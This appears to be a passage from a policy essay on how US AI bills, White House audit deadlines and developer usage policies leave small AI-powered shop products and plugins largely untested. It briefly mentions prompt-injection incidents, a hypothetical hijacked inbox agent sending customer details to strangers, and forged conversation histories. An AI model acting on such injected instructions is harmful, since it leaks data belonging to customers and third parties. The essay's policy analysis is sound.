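A bill on models can leave out nearly everything that goes wrong in a shop. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. EchoLeak and the Cline incident both fell far below these thresholds. A plugin flaw that led to small thefts from thousands of shops would also fall below them if each theft counted as a separate incident.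 The text also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

The bill would still give product makers useful information. According to a July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it would require a public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Breaking the rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither it nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The same restriction on financial interests is sensible for anyone who hires an independent tester, including a plugin company.

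The bill's supporters left small companies out on purpose. Congressman Scott Franklin said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill focused on a handful of companies and not on startups. Under the July text, the regulator could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them, so it couldn't use them to extend the bill to smaller companies. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

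Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. Approval of a model would not cover the tools and documents a shop adds afterwards.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Celeste Maloy, the one Republican among its three sponsors, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

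The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could matter for products, because models affect outsiders mainly through the tools that product makers connect to them. If a hijacked inbox agent sent a customer's details to a stranger, the developer might have to pay even though the shop had chosen the agent's permissions. Developers would then have a strong reason to test more products or forbid risky ones. But a shop that expected the developer to pay might be less careful with permissions, so a court or a later version of the bill would need to divide the cost between them.

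The White House has moved faster than Congress on outside testing. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That deadline also applies only to model developers.

### What developers demand from product makers

Contracts cover many products that these laws do not. Anyone who builds on a commercial model has to accept its developer's usage policy, and the developer can cut off access. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires companies that advise consumers on subjects such as law or health to disclose their use of AI and have a qualified professional review the output.

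These policies mostly forbid harmful uses and don't prescribe tests. OpenAI's guidance for developers recommends attacking an application before launch, but the garden shop doesn't have to do this or show anyone the results. Williams and colleagues note that some model developers' terms also disclaim liability for changes that customers make to a model.

App reviews go a little further. OpenAI reviews apps before listing them in ChatGPT and expects their makers to correctly label any tool that can change or delete data. But this review doesn't cover assistants that shops run on their own websites through the API. For the florist, the reviewers of the website platform matter more. WordPress volunteers already check new plugins for security mistakes before adding them to the official directory. They could also check whether visitors can forge a conversation history, which would protect businesses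 that don't know about message roles.

Developers sometimes enforce their policies. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the account of a company whose chatbot imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A year later, it told an engineer to stop using its model to aim and fire a motorised rifle in response to spoken commands. OpenAI suspended the maker of the AI teddy bear only after a consumer group published its tests of the toy.

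These cases show that OpenAI can act quickly once it knows about a product, but not how many unsafe products it misses. They all concern forbidden uses or harmful content, and none involved a company that had merely failed to test its software. A product maker could easily stay within the usage policy until its assistant leaks addresses.

Model developers could look for some of these faults because they receive the complete requests that products send. A program could flag a product that regularly puts customer reviews in the system prompt and warn its maker. This would require scanning customers' messages, and some companies pay for access on the condition that the developer doesn't store those messages. A developer could avoid much of this problem by offering the check as a tool that plugin companies run on invented conversations before releasing each new version.
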